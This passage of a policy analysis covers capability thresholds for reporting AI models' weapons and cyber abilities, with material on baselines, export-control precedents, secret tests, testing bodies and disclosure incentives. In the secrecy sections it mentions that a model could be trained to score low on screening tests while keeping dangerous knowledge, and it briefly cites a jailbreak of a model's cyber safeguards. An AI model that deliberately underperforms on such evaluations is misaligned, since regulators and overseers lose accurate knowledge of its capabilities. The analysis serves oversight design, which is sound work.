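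Converting a score from one test to another is less exact for AI because the two tests may measure different skills. A model that is good at recalling facts but bad at planning could pass one and fail the other. Officials would need to compare models from several developers and keep using both tests for a while.

### Models that improve after release

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. A model below the threshold in March could be above it in September because its developer has connected it to new tools or users have found better ways to prompt it.

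Under the US House text of the FRONTIER Act, a significant change in how a developer offers a model, such as a new feature or the release of its parameters, is a reason to assess the risk again. The bill doesn't cover outsiders who build better software around an unchanged model. The US House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act extends the reporting duty to anyone who modifies a covered model enough to meet the threshold, for example by training it further. This duty can be enforced against an identifiable company, but not against an anonymous person who retrains a downloaded model.

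A law could require developers to retest a model every six months for as long as they offer it, using the best tools then available. To limit the work, it could require this only for each developer's most capable model. A developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but a late report would still let officials strengthen other defenses, such as the screening of DNA orders.

### A baseline that moves

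Uplift is measured against a baseline, so it can shrink when the baseline rises. Suppose a company sells a better model each year, and a year later anyone can download an equally good one for free. Suppose also that the law requires a report when a model raises the share of novices who pass a laboratory task by at least 10 percentage points. With the tools available in 2023, 10 percent of novices pass.

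| Year | Pass rate with the new model | Pass rate with the best free tools | Gain over 2023 tools | Gain over current free tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 28% | 20% | 18 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 36% | 28% | 26 points | 8 points |
| 4 | 44% | 36% | 34 points | 8 points |

With a baseline fixed at 2023, the company would report every year. If the baseline moved, it would report only in Year 1, even though the share of novices who could pass using only free tools would rise from 10 to 36 percent. A company could also shrink its measured gains by releasing smaller improvements more often. If the threshold were an absolute level of 40 percent, regardless of the baseline, the company would not report until Year 4.

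The moving baseline is useful to an official deciding whether to halt a model's release, because it measures how much the halt would prevent. If anyone can already download a model that gets 36 percent of novices through the task, blocking one that gets 44 percent through prevents an increase of only 8 percentage points. But an official who wants to know how many people could now make a weapon needs the 44 percent figure, and under the moving baseline nobody would have to report it.

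The fixed baseline gives that warning, but testers will find it harder each year to recreate. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and many web pages contain AI-written text. Testers could block the AI features and supply saved copies of older pages, but they couldn't remove what participants had already learned from AI models at school or work. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use fixed-date baselines, will face this problem.

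An absolute level avoids this problem because it has no comparison group, but it may count things people can already do without AI. In the 153-person laboratory trial, 55 percent of those without AI grew cells, so a model that gave no help would have passed an absolute level of 40 percent on that task. Absolute levels make more sense for tasks that almost nobody can do unaided, or for a model that does the work itself.

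The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also becomes harder to meet as the most advanced models improve, because it compares other models with them. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition while remaining just as useful to an attacker, although the presumption based on training compute would still apply to it.

The fixed baseline is the best of the three for early warning, provided that the law limits repeat reports. A developer could report only when its models first gain 10, 20 and 30 points over the 2023 tools. In the example, it would report in Years 1, 3 and 4. Each report should also give the gain over current free tools, which officials would need if they were considering a halt.

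### What officials can change

The laws and bills differ in which of these repairs they allow.

| Law or bill | What officials can do | What they can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending; update the rules for safety frameworks | A dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Set the thresholds for coverage; add reportable capabilities | A weapons clause that Congress has made too broad |
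| EU AI Act | Move the compute threshold either way; add benchmarks and indicators; designate individual models | A definition based on general ability rather than weapons |
| California's SB 53 | Recommend new definitions of who is covered | Anything, until the legislature acts |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would have to review them at least every two years and publish its reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. The power to raise them would help if training became so cheap that the law began to cover small companies whose models posed little danger. But the bill also requires Commerce to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with half the compute, Commerce could note this in its review but could not lower the threshold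 in response.

The bill's provisions for keeping tests current are better. An outside evaluator applying for a license would have to explain how its methods would keep pace with the technology, and Commerce could revoke the license if those methods became obsolete. But these evaluators would assess only the very largest developers.

Commerce would have the broadest power under the AI Incident Reporting Act, because it could add any capability related to serious harm to national security or public safety. The bill leaves the baseline open, and Commerce could choose one through ordinary regulations. But the bill sets no date for a review, so Commerce could leave its first thresholds in place for years if it had other priorities.

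The EU's experience suggests that a power to update a threshold isn't enough to keep it current. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the thresholds when necessary. A delegated act is a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The text in force on July 27 still had the original figure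 of 10^25 operations.

The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk without changing the threshold. Under Article 52 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), it may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This is useful for a capable model trained with little compute, if officials know about it.

California has moved away from automatic updates. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly regulations updating the definition of a covered model. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations to address opponents' concerns.

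The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the yearly report responds to the possibility that efficiency gains will produce riskier models below 10^26 operations. But the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists only three definitions for review, all concerning who is covered. The list omits "catastrophic risk", the definition that contains the phrase "expert-level assistance", so the weapons standard would stay the same even if the legislature adopted every recommendation.

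### Chemicals, plutonium and computers

Governments have used technical thresholds for weapons-related goods for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, member states declare industrial plants that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals in a year. For chemicals on the treaty's second list (Schedule 2), the amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. For those on the third, which industry uses in bulk, it is 30 tonnes.

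The amounts have lasted better than the lists. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Members agreed in November 2019 to add it and related chemicals, the first changes to the schedules in the treaty's history, and the additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The weapon was already illegal, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but its absence from the schedules left a gap in the routine declarations. An AI law could copy this structure with a broad standard that covers unforeseen cases and a list of what companies should check.

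The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around a "significant quantity" of material. This is the approximate amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The definition resembles the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic and OpenAI have used. The agency has kept these figures since the 1970s, though critics say they are too high. The figures don't need yearly revision because better computers don't change how plutonium behaves. States also keep accounts of much smaller amounts, so inspectors can learn of material before a significant quantity builds up.

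US limits on computer exports are the closest precedent, because computers improved as quickly as AI does. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a license to ship computers that exceeded them.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General limit |
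| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for others | To countries such as China, India and Russia |
| 2001 | 85,000 | To the same group |
| 2002 | 190,000 | To the same group |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, although the later figures covered fewer countries. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary computers were getting so much faster. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

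A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS itself had become a poor basis for export control, but the government didn't replace it until 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the old formula could overstate the scientific computing power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. The formula also didn't distinguish these machines from vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for national security.

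The new formula counted only high-precision operations and gave them a weight of 0.9 on vector machines and 0.3 on others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so vector machines needed a license above about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other machines above 2.5 trillion. Governments soon raised that limit too, after a meeting in December 2009, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

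In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security found an outdated computer limit in a section on how to process license applications. The main limit had risen several times, but officials had repeatedly overlooked this separate one. To avoid this, an AI law should state each number once and refer to it everywhere else.

### Where the comparison fails

A model's score on a capability test depends on the testers' prompts, their tools and the people they recruit, so a low score may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough. Plutonium is easier to measure reliably. Two inspectors who weigh the same plutonium with good scales will get nearly the same answer, and a low weight shows that there is little material.

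Plutonium also stays the same weight in storage, while a stored model can become more useful when someone writes better software for it. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium reduces the owner's stock by that amount, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original, then make a thousand more copies. Amounts of a chemical can be added together, but the uplift from different models can't always be. Two models that each give novices 5 points of uplift might give 10 points together, or only 5 if they help with the same step.

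Computer speed was easier to handle than model capability, because an exporter could calculate it from the design without running a test. This makes the old export limits more like a compute threshold than a capability threshold. They show how often governments may need to revise a number, but they are little help in measuring what a model can do.

### Dividing the threshold into layers

Some parts of a threshold go out of date faster than others, so it makes sense to put those parts in documents that officials can change more quickly. One workable division has four layers.

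| Layer | What it contains | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The harm standard, the duty to report and the date of the baseline | When the legislature amends it |
| Regulation | The level of uplift and the probability that triggers a report | After public comment, in either direction, with a review at least every two years |
| Technical guidance | Approved tests, scoring rules and conversions from old tests to new ones | Expires after a year unless officials renew or replace it |
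| Interim order | A newly discovered capability that the regulation misses | At once, for up to 180 days |

The harm standard belongs in the statute because it hardly depends on technology. A disaster that kills more than 50 people is as bad in 2036 as in 2026. The baseline date belongs there too, because an official could otherwise eliminate most reports just by moving it from 2023 to the present.

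The level needs to be easier to change, since nobody knows yet whether 10 points of uplift is too many or too few. Regulators should be able to lower it as well as raise it, unlike the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. Tests will need replacing most often. An expiry date forces officials to review the tests even if nobody complains, and the published conversion lets outsiders check that a new test hasn't changed the level.

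Some of the tests will have to stay secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules have long combined public limits with classified methods of assessment. She suggests a similar system for AI, with a public screen that officials update and secret tests behind it. A company would then know that it had to submit a model for testing, but would not see the test questions.

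The interim order is for capabilities that the regulation did not anticipate. Suppose the regulation covers only help to novices, and a developer discovers that its model can run an automated laboratory without human involvement. An order could require every covered developer to report that capability within seven days. The order would lapse after six months unless officials wrote a permanent rule. US agencies can already skip public comment when they have good cause, but a company could challenge that in court, so an explicit power to issue interim orders is safer. There is a precedent in export control, where the Commerce Department used a temporary category in January 2020 to restrict certain AI software for analyzing satellite and aerial images, initially for one year.

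### Regulatory drift

Flexible thresholds can drift away from what the legislature intended, as the US limit on computer exports shows. In 1997, Congress required the president to justify each increase in the limit by addressing whether similar computers were available abroad, all the military uses of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the justification for the 2006 limit did not fully meet these three requirements. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need a license under the 2006 limit.

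The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that many exported computers were obsolete or soon would be. The GAO answered that a machine the US government no longer finds useful may still have military value to another country. The same objection applies to a moving baseline for AI, because a model can look unremarkable beside its rivals and still be capable enough to help an attacker.

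The higher limits may have been sensible, since controlling desktop computers would have achieved little. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already found that the executive branch hadn't clearly stated which security interests the limits protected. Without such a statement, it is hard to judge whether a new limit is too high. If the statute included a harm standard, critics could measure each change against it.

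Requiring officials to give reasons wasn't enough in 2006, because the new limit took effect even though their justification had gaps. An AI law could delay any loosening of the threshold until an independent reviewer had confirmed that the justification was complete. That would delay some good changes, but sending a few unnecessary reports in the meantime would harm a company much less than being unable to sell its product.

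Thresholds can also become too broad if officials keep adding capabilities until almost every model needs a report. The AI Incident Reporting Act could allow this because it lets officials add "any other capability". Companies could challenge an addition in court, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A power limited to the four weapon types and the harm standard would be easier to defend.

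### Unpredictability

Developers plan large training runs months ahead and don't want the rules to change halfway through. When California's Department of Technology makes its recommendations, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on all three. A capability threshold fails on the first, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

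A law can still make the duty to test predictable by tying it to compute, so that only the result is uncertain. Drug companies similarly know which trials they must run but not how the trials will turn out. To give companies notice, the FRONTIER Act would also delay new coverage thresholds until at least 180 days after publication and apply them only to later obligations. The same delay would suit ordinary changes to the level of uplift.

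Interim orders couldn't wait that long. They would be unpredictable by design, which would be a strong objection if they could stop a release. An unexpected duty to send a confidential report takes a company some staff time, so the law should limit interim orders to requiring reports and leave decisions to halt a release to a slower process.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early can entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait can leave society exposed to serious risks. Expiry dates make early action less risky because a bad test would lapse after a year instead of staying in a statute until the legislature found time to remove it.

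## Who should set the threshold and receive the reports?

The US government already has one capability threshold for AI models, which President Trump created with Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The threshold covers only cyber capability and its level is secret, but the order is the best available test of how officials might run a threshold for CBRN weapons.

### The 2026 executive order

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for cyber capabilities. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director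 makes that determination after consulting White House advisers and other agencies.

The Commerce Department, which houses the model-testing center CAISI, has only a consulting role. A draft in May didn't include even that role, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order says it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

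Companies can therefore decline, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that those that do may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme would have gaps if a major developer stayed out or if officials defined covered models too narrowly.

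### What is known about the framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials discussed the framework at the White House the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor, although they were keeping the document private.

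Few people have seen the White House AI framework, and officials have generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). But the government is already using it. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

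By early December 2026, the administration had apparently neither published the framework nor extended it to CBRN weapons. CAISI does test models for biological and chemical risks, but under separate voluntary agreements with developers. In May, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

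In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, the companies promised internal controls in areas including biosecurity and chemical threats (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). But the Accord is voluntary and relies on what Trump called "self-policing", so it is no substitute for a duty to report.

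### The dispute over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep tests secret. Published questions could guide attackers. They would also make it much easier for a developer to avoid a report by training its model to fail those questions while leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge intact. With most benchmarks, the worry is instead that developers will train their models to score too well.

A Semafor columnist defends the framework's secrecy on different grounds. He argues that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could be strategically valuable for cyber offense and defense. He also thinks critics overestimate what is being hidden, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The second point weakens the case for secrecy, since officials with little to hide could publish an outline of their process with little harm.

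The main objection to a secret threshold is that companies can't know whether it applies to them. This matters less while the scheme is voluntary and a developer can ask, but it would matter a great deal under a law with fines of up to $2 million a day, as in Moran's bill, because US courts generally expect the government to give people fair notice of a rule before punishing them for breaking it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that classification may let the government widen or narrow the scope of its review without telling the public.

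Outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret test. If graders marked every refusal as a wrong answer, for example, no independent researcher could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director has too much unchecked authority because the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them gain undue influence over their regulator (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, whose affiliated foundation had opposed the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting rule. They accepted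 that officials might have to withhold some parts for security. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the document earlier that month.

There is a strong case for keeping test questions, answers and detailed results secret, but a weak one for hiding the threshold's type of capability, level, baseline and standard of evidence. For example, an attacker learns almost nothing from a rule that developers must report a gain of 10 percentage points over internet search.

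### A public trigger with classified tests

De Mooy's proposal for a public screen backed by secret tests follows the example of encryption controls. Export rules long set their limits by the length, in bits, of the key that protects a message, so a company could check its product's key length to see whether the rules applied.

An AI developer can't find out on its own how its model scores on a classified test. If the legal duty to report depended on that score, the developer would have nothing to report until the government had tested the model. The duty therefore has to depend on something the developer can measure itself.

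A law could do this in two stages. A company would first run a public screening test or its own trial, and report any result above a published level. The government would then run its secret tests and tell the company the outcome. The secret result would decide only what happened after the report, so no company would be fined for misjudging a number it wasn't allowed to see.

The public screen should be set low, because officials can use secret tests to clear a harmless model but can't test a dangerous one they never receive. Suppose developers train 40 models in a year and 6 have the dangerous capability. A screen set high might flag 4 of the 6 and 2 harmless models, so the government would test 6 models and miss 2 dangerous ones. A screen set low might flag all 6 and 9 harmless models, so the government would test 15 models and miss no dangerous ones.

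A developer could still train a model to score low on the public screen, so the law should ban deliberately lowering a score and require developers to report a low-scoring model if other good evidence suggests it can help develop weapons.

The remaining danger is that the secret test drifts from the published level. Annual statistics would help, and De Mooy wants the government to publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If 3 of 15 models crossed the threshold one year and 12 of 15 the next, Congress could ask whether the models or the test had changed. She also wants companies to get a written explanation of each decision, with only narrow redactions, and a right to appeal to another authority.

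With those additions, the middle course is better than full publication or full secrecy. It gives up some predictability, because a company would know before training that it must run the screen, but not what the government would conclude.

### The order that took Claude offline

Without a published threshold, the government can restrict a model with little warning, as it did ten days after Trump signed the executive order. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*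 (2026)).

The government was reportedly reacting to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave users access to Fable's cyber capabilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The government didn't publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

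On June 26, Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactive work on security, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

Much of the disagreement was about the baseline. Anthropic compared the jailbroken model with its competitors and found no uplift. Officials may have compared it with a world without such tools, or worried more about what the same technique could unlock next than about this demonstration. A published rule would have specified the baseline and whether to test with safeguards on or off. Early access didn't prevent the surprise, even though Anthropic had worked with US officials and the UK AI Security Institute for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards.

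Mayer Brown says the public record supports a finding of risk, given the offensive capabilities reported in these models, but it calls Commerce's worldwide license requirement unprecedented. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of its published opinions suggested that using software remotely isn't an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

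The government could issue a similar order if it discovered that a model could help develop weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce may send a company a private letter saying it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Anthropic letter cited other powers, but officials worried about a model's help with biological weapons could try using this one, again without publishing a threshold.

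Officials need a way to act quickly on a danger that no rule anticipated, but they could still publish their reasons soon afterwards. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could set technical limits for AI models through the temporary export category it used for image-analysis software in 2020. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

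### Who could set and check the level

Setting the threshold and testing models against it are different jobs. The threshold reflects a judgment about how much risk the public should accept, so an agency that must consult the public and answer to Congress should set it. Testing needs specialists, and no single body has all of them.

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|
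| CAISI | Experience testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Small budget and doubtful independence | Biological and chemical tests |
| NSA | Secure facilities and cyber expertise | Publishes little; weapons science isn't its specialty | Cyber tests |
| Energy Department | Classified nuclear knowledge | Limited experience of testing AI companies' models | Nuclear and radiological tests |
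| UK AI Security Institute | A budget about eight times CAISI's | No power over US companies | Repeating important tests |
| Private evaluators | Can work inside companies during development | May depend on those companies for access and income | Checking how companies test |

**CAISI** is the obvious candidate for biological and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to play a meaningful part in reviews even under the NSA-led order, because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. But the center is in poor shape, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

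CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. The 153-person laboratory trial of 2025 would have used 19 percent of that, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would use about 80 percent. CAISI could run question benchmarks and expert red-teaming on that budget, but not regular human trials.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. That might bring the center more money and influence, but it could let political staff soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed a favored company. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, which makes such interference harder to detect.

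**The NSA** can handle secrets and has far more resources, but assessing a model's help with growing cells is outside its usual work. The American AI Security Act would still make it the reviewer for chemical, biological and radiological risks. If Congress chose the NSA, the agency would have to bring in weapons scientists from elsewhere.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, are independently run but work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is about cyber capability, but the idea suits weapons at least as well, because most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are also centers of this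 kind, and several of them employ biologists and chemists as well as nuclear scientists.

The **UK AI Security Institute** shows what a better-funded body can do. Like CAISI, it tests models before release by agreement with developers, but Levi and colleagues describe its role as more institutionalized. A US law could hardly make a foreign agency the first to receive reports of weapons capabilities, and the institute couldn't see American nuclear secrets without special arrangements. It could still repeat a biological test, which would be useful because two laboratories are less likely to make the same mistake.

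**Private evaluators** would have the largest role under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, where they would be expected to warn the government about serious dangers. California's SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use such evaluators, although Governor Newsom's November recommendations would add independent testing. Evaluators can start work long before a model reaches a government laboratory, but companies in voluntary evaluations can limit what the evaluators see or stop using them.

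An evaluator that expects a company to hire it again also has a reason to be lenient. A licensing agency could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators to companies and fixing the evaluators' fees. Even then, evaluators shouldn't set the threshold, because companies would favor the ones with the most forgiving interpretation.

Commerce should set the threshold through public rulemaking and receive the reports, while CAISI and the Energy Department test models' ability to help develop the weapons each agency knows best. Commerce is an imperfect choice because it also promotes American industry. Congress could compensate for this by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring that a copy of every finding go to the relevant committees.

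### What evidence a report should contain

Whoever receives a report needs enough detail to judge the test behind it. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, sets out what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It is meant for the public reports that accompany new models and includes a three-page template.

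| STREAM group | What an official would want to know |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which kind of attacker and which part of a weapons project the test represents |
| Test construction and scoring | How many questions or tasks there were, who wrote them and how graders marked them |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, and whether safeguards were on |
| Model performance | The score, how much it varied and how many times the testers ran the test |
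| Baseline performance | What people scored without the model, and who those people were |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and what result would have changed its mind |

If a company reports only that its model scored 60 percent on a virology test, an official can't tell whether to worry. If the company also reports that experts scored 22 percent, that the model had no internet access and that it refused a tenth of the questions, the official can see that the model outscored the experts and that its score may understate its ability.

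The last group matters most for a legal threshold, because a developer that states in advance which results would be alarming can't easily explain them away afterwards.

STREAM improves how companies describe a test, but a well-described test can still be a poor one. It concentrates on benchmarks, so a law would also need to require details about human trials, such as how many participants dropped out. It doesn't cover tests of whether a model can help develop radiological or nuclear weapons. A confidential report could go further than STREAM asks of a public one by including sample answers, if the company sent them over a secure government system.

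### From report to response

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest account of what should happen next. Their 2024 proposal, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, adapts a cybersecurity practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Under the proposal, "finders" report dual-use capabilities to the coordinator, which alerts "defenders".

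**Intake** would accept both required and voluntary reports. Developers would send most of them, but independent researchers also discover what models can do. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to publish clear procedures for receiving these researchers' findings. They also want Congress to name the coordinator and clarify the law for people who report from outside government.

During **triage**, the coordinator would decide which reports need attention first. The proposal calls for a common scale modeled on a cybersecurity scale that sorts software flaws by how urgently someone must act. For a weapons capability, the coordinator might ask how strong the evidence is, how many people can already use the model and whether anyone could strengthen a defense in time. O'Brien and colleagues warn about over-reporting, citing the US hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has had problems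 managing its reports.

The coordinator would then **pass the report to defenders** in working groups, each with a lead agency. O'Brien and colleagues want the president or Congress to choose those agencies so that it is clear who is responsible for each risk. A group on biological weapons might include health officials, the FBI and the people who oversee DNA screening. Each recipient should get only the information it needs. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target, and a store of weapons findings would be an especially attractive target.

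In the earlier example of a model that doubled novices' success on a laboratory task, the developer reported by March 8 and planned to release the model on June 1. The coordinator could check the evidence and alert the working group within a few days, and CAISI could run its own quick tests by April 7. If the tests supported the finding, defenders would have almost eight weeks before release to tighten DNA screening and check whether rival models had the same ability.

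**Follow-up** would continue after release. Software companies can often fix a flaw with an update, but improving the world's defenses against disease may take years. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, an open-source biological design tool becomes noticeably better at designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, so the government tracks its progress and develops countermeasures gradually. Even when a second test doesn't support the original finding, officials should keep the record, because the developer's next model may cross the threshold.

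The executive order creates part of this system for cyber risks by telling the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that checks software vulnerabilities and coordinates repairs with industry. But the clearinghouse handles software flaws, not model capabilities, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. A coordinator for weapons reports would need its own funding and staff before the first report arrived. It would also need a deadline for telling the developer what officials had done with the report.

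## Would a duty to report discourage testing?

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the seven-day reporting deadline starts when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that its model can give dangerous help. The US House of Representatives text does not require developers to test their models, so a developer could avoid reporting by not testing.

Suppose two companies train equally dangerous models. One spends $2 million on a laboratory trial, finds that its model doubles novices' success and has to report it. The other skips the trial and has nothing to report. Testing has brought the careful company attention from officials and perhaps a delayed release, on top of the cost of the trial.

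### Why a company might prefer not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares two rules for companies that can pay to find out how risky their products are. Under mandatory disclosure, a company must tell buyers whatever it learns. Under voluntary disclosure, it can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are wary of a company that discloses nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested.

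In an invented example, half of all products are low-risk and half are high-risk. A company earns $64 million if buyers know its product is low-risk, $16 million if they know it is high-risk, and $36 million if they think the two are equally likely. Where the law allows companies to stay silent, buyers are suspicious of those that do, and those companies earn $25 million.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
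|---|---|---|
| Average earnings if the company tests | $40 million (half the time 64, half 16) | $44.5 million (half the time 64, half 25) |
| Earnings if it doesn't test | $36 million | $25 million |
| Gain from testing, before the cost of the test | $4 million | $19.5 million |

A $10 million test is worth buying only if disclosure is voluntary. Suppose testing would cost $2 million each for 100 companies, $10 million each for another 100 and $30 million each for a third 100. If disclosure is voluntary, the first 200 companies test, and the 100 that get bad results don't disclose them. If disclosure is mandatory, only the first 100 test, but the 50 that get bad results disclose them.

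Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule could be better for society. Voluntary disclosure encourages more testing, which produces more good news and leads people to buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. That matters little for a weapons warning, because officials mainly need the bad news. In the example, the duty halves testing but raises the bad results disclosed from zero to 50. But a company that tests in private may fix the problems it finds, a benefit that Polinsky and Shavell's analysis leaves out.

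Their assumptions also fit AI imperfectly. They assume that the product harms its buyers, who then pay less for it, and that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a company has a test result. A weapon developed with an AI model would mostly harm people other than the model's buyers, and a confidential report wouldn't put off customers. The developer would worry instead about a delayed release, a government order or a leak. The milder those consequences are, the less reason the developer has to avoid testing.

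In the same analysis, the two disclosure rules have identical effects if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, because buyers know they will be compensated. Such liability would work less well for weapons, because an attack could cost far more than a developer could pay and victims might never prove that a model had helped.

### A separate duty to test

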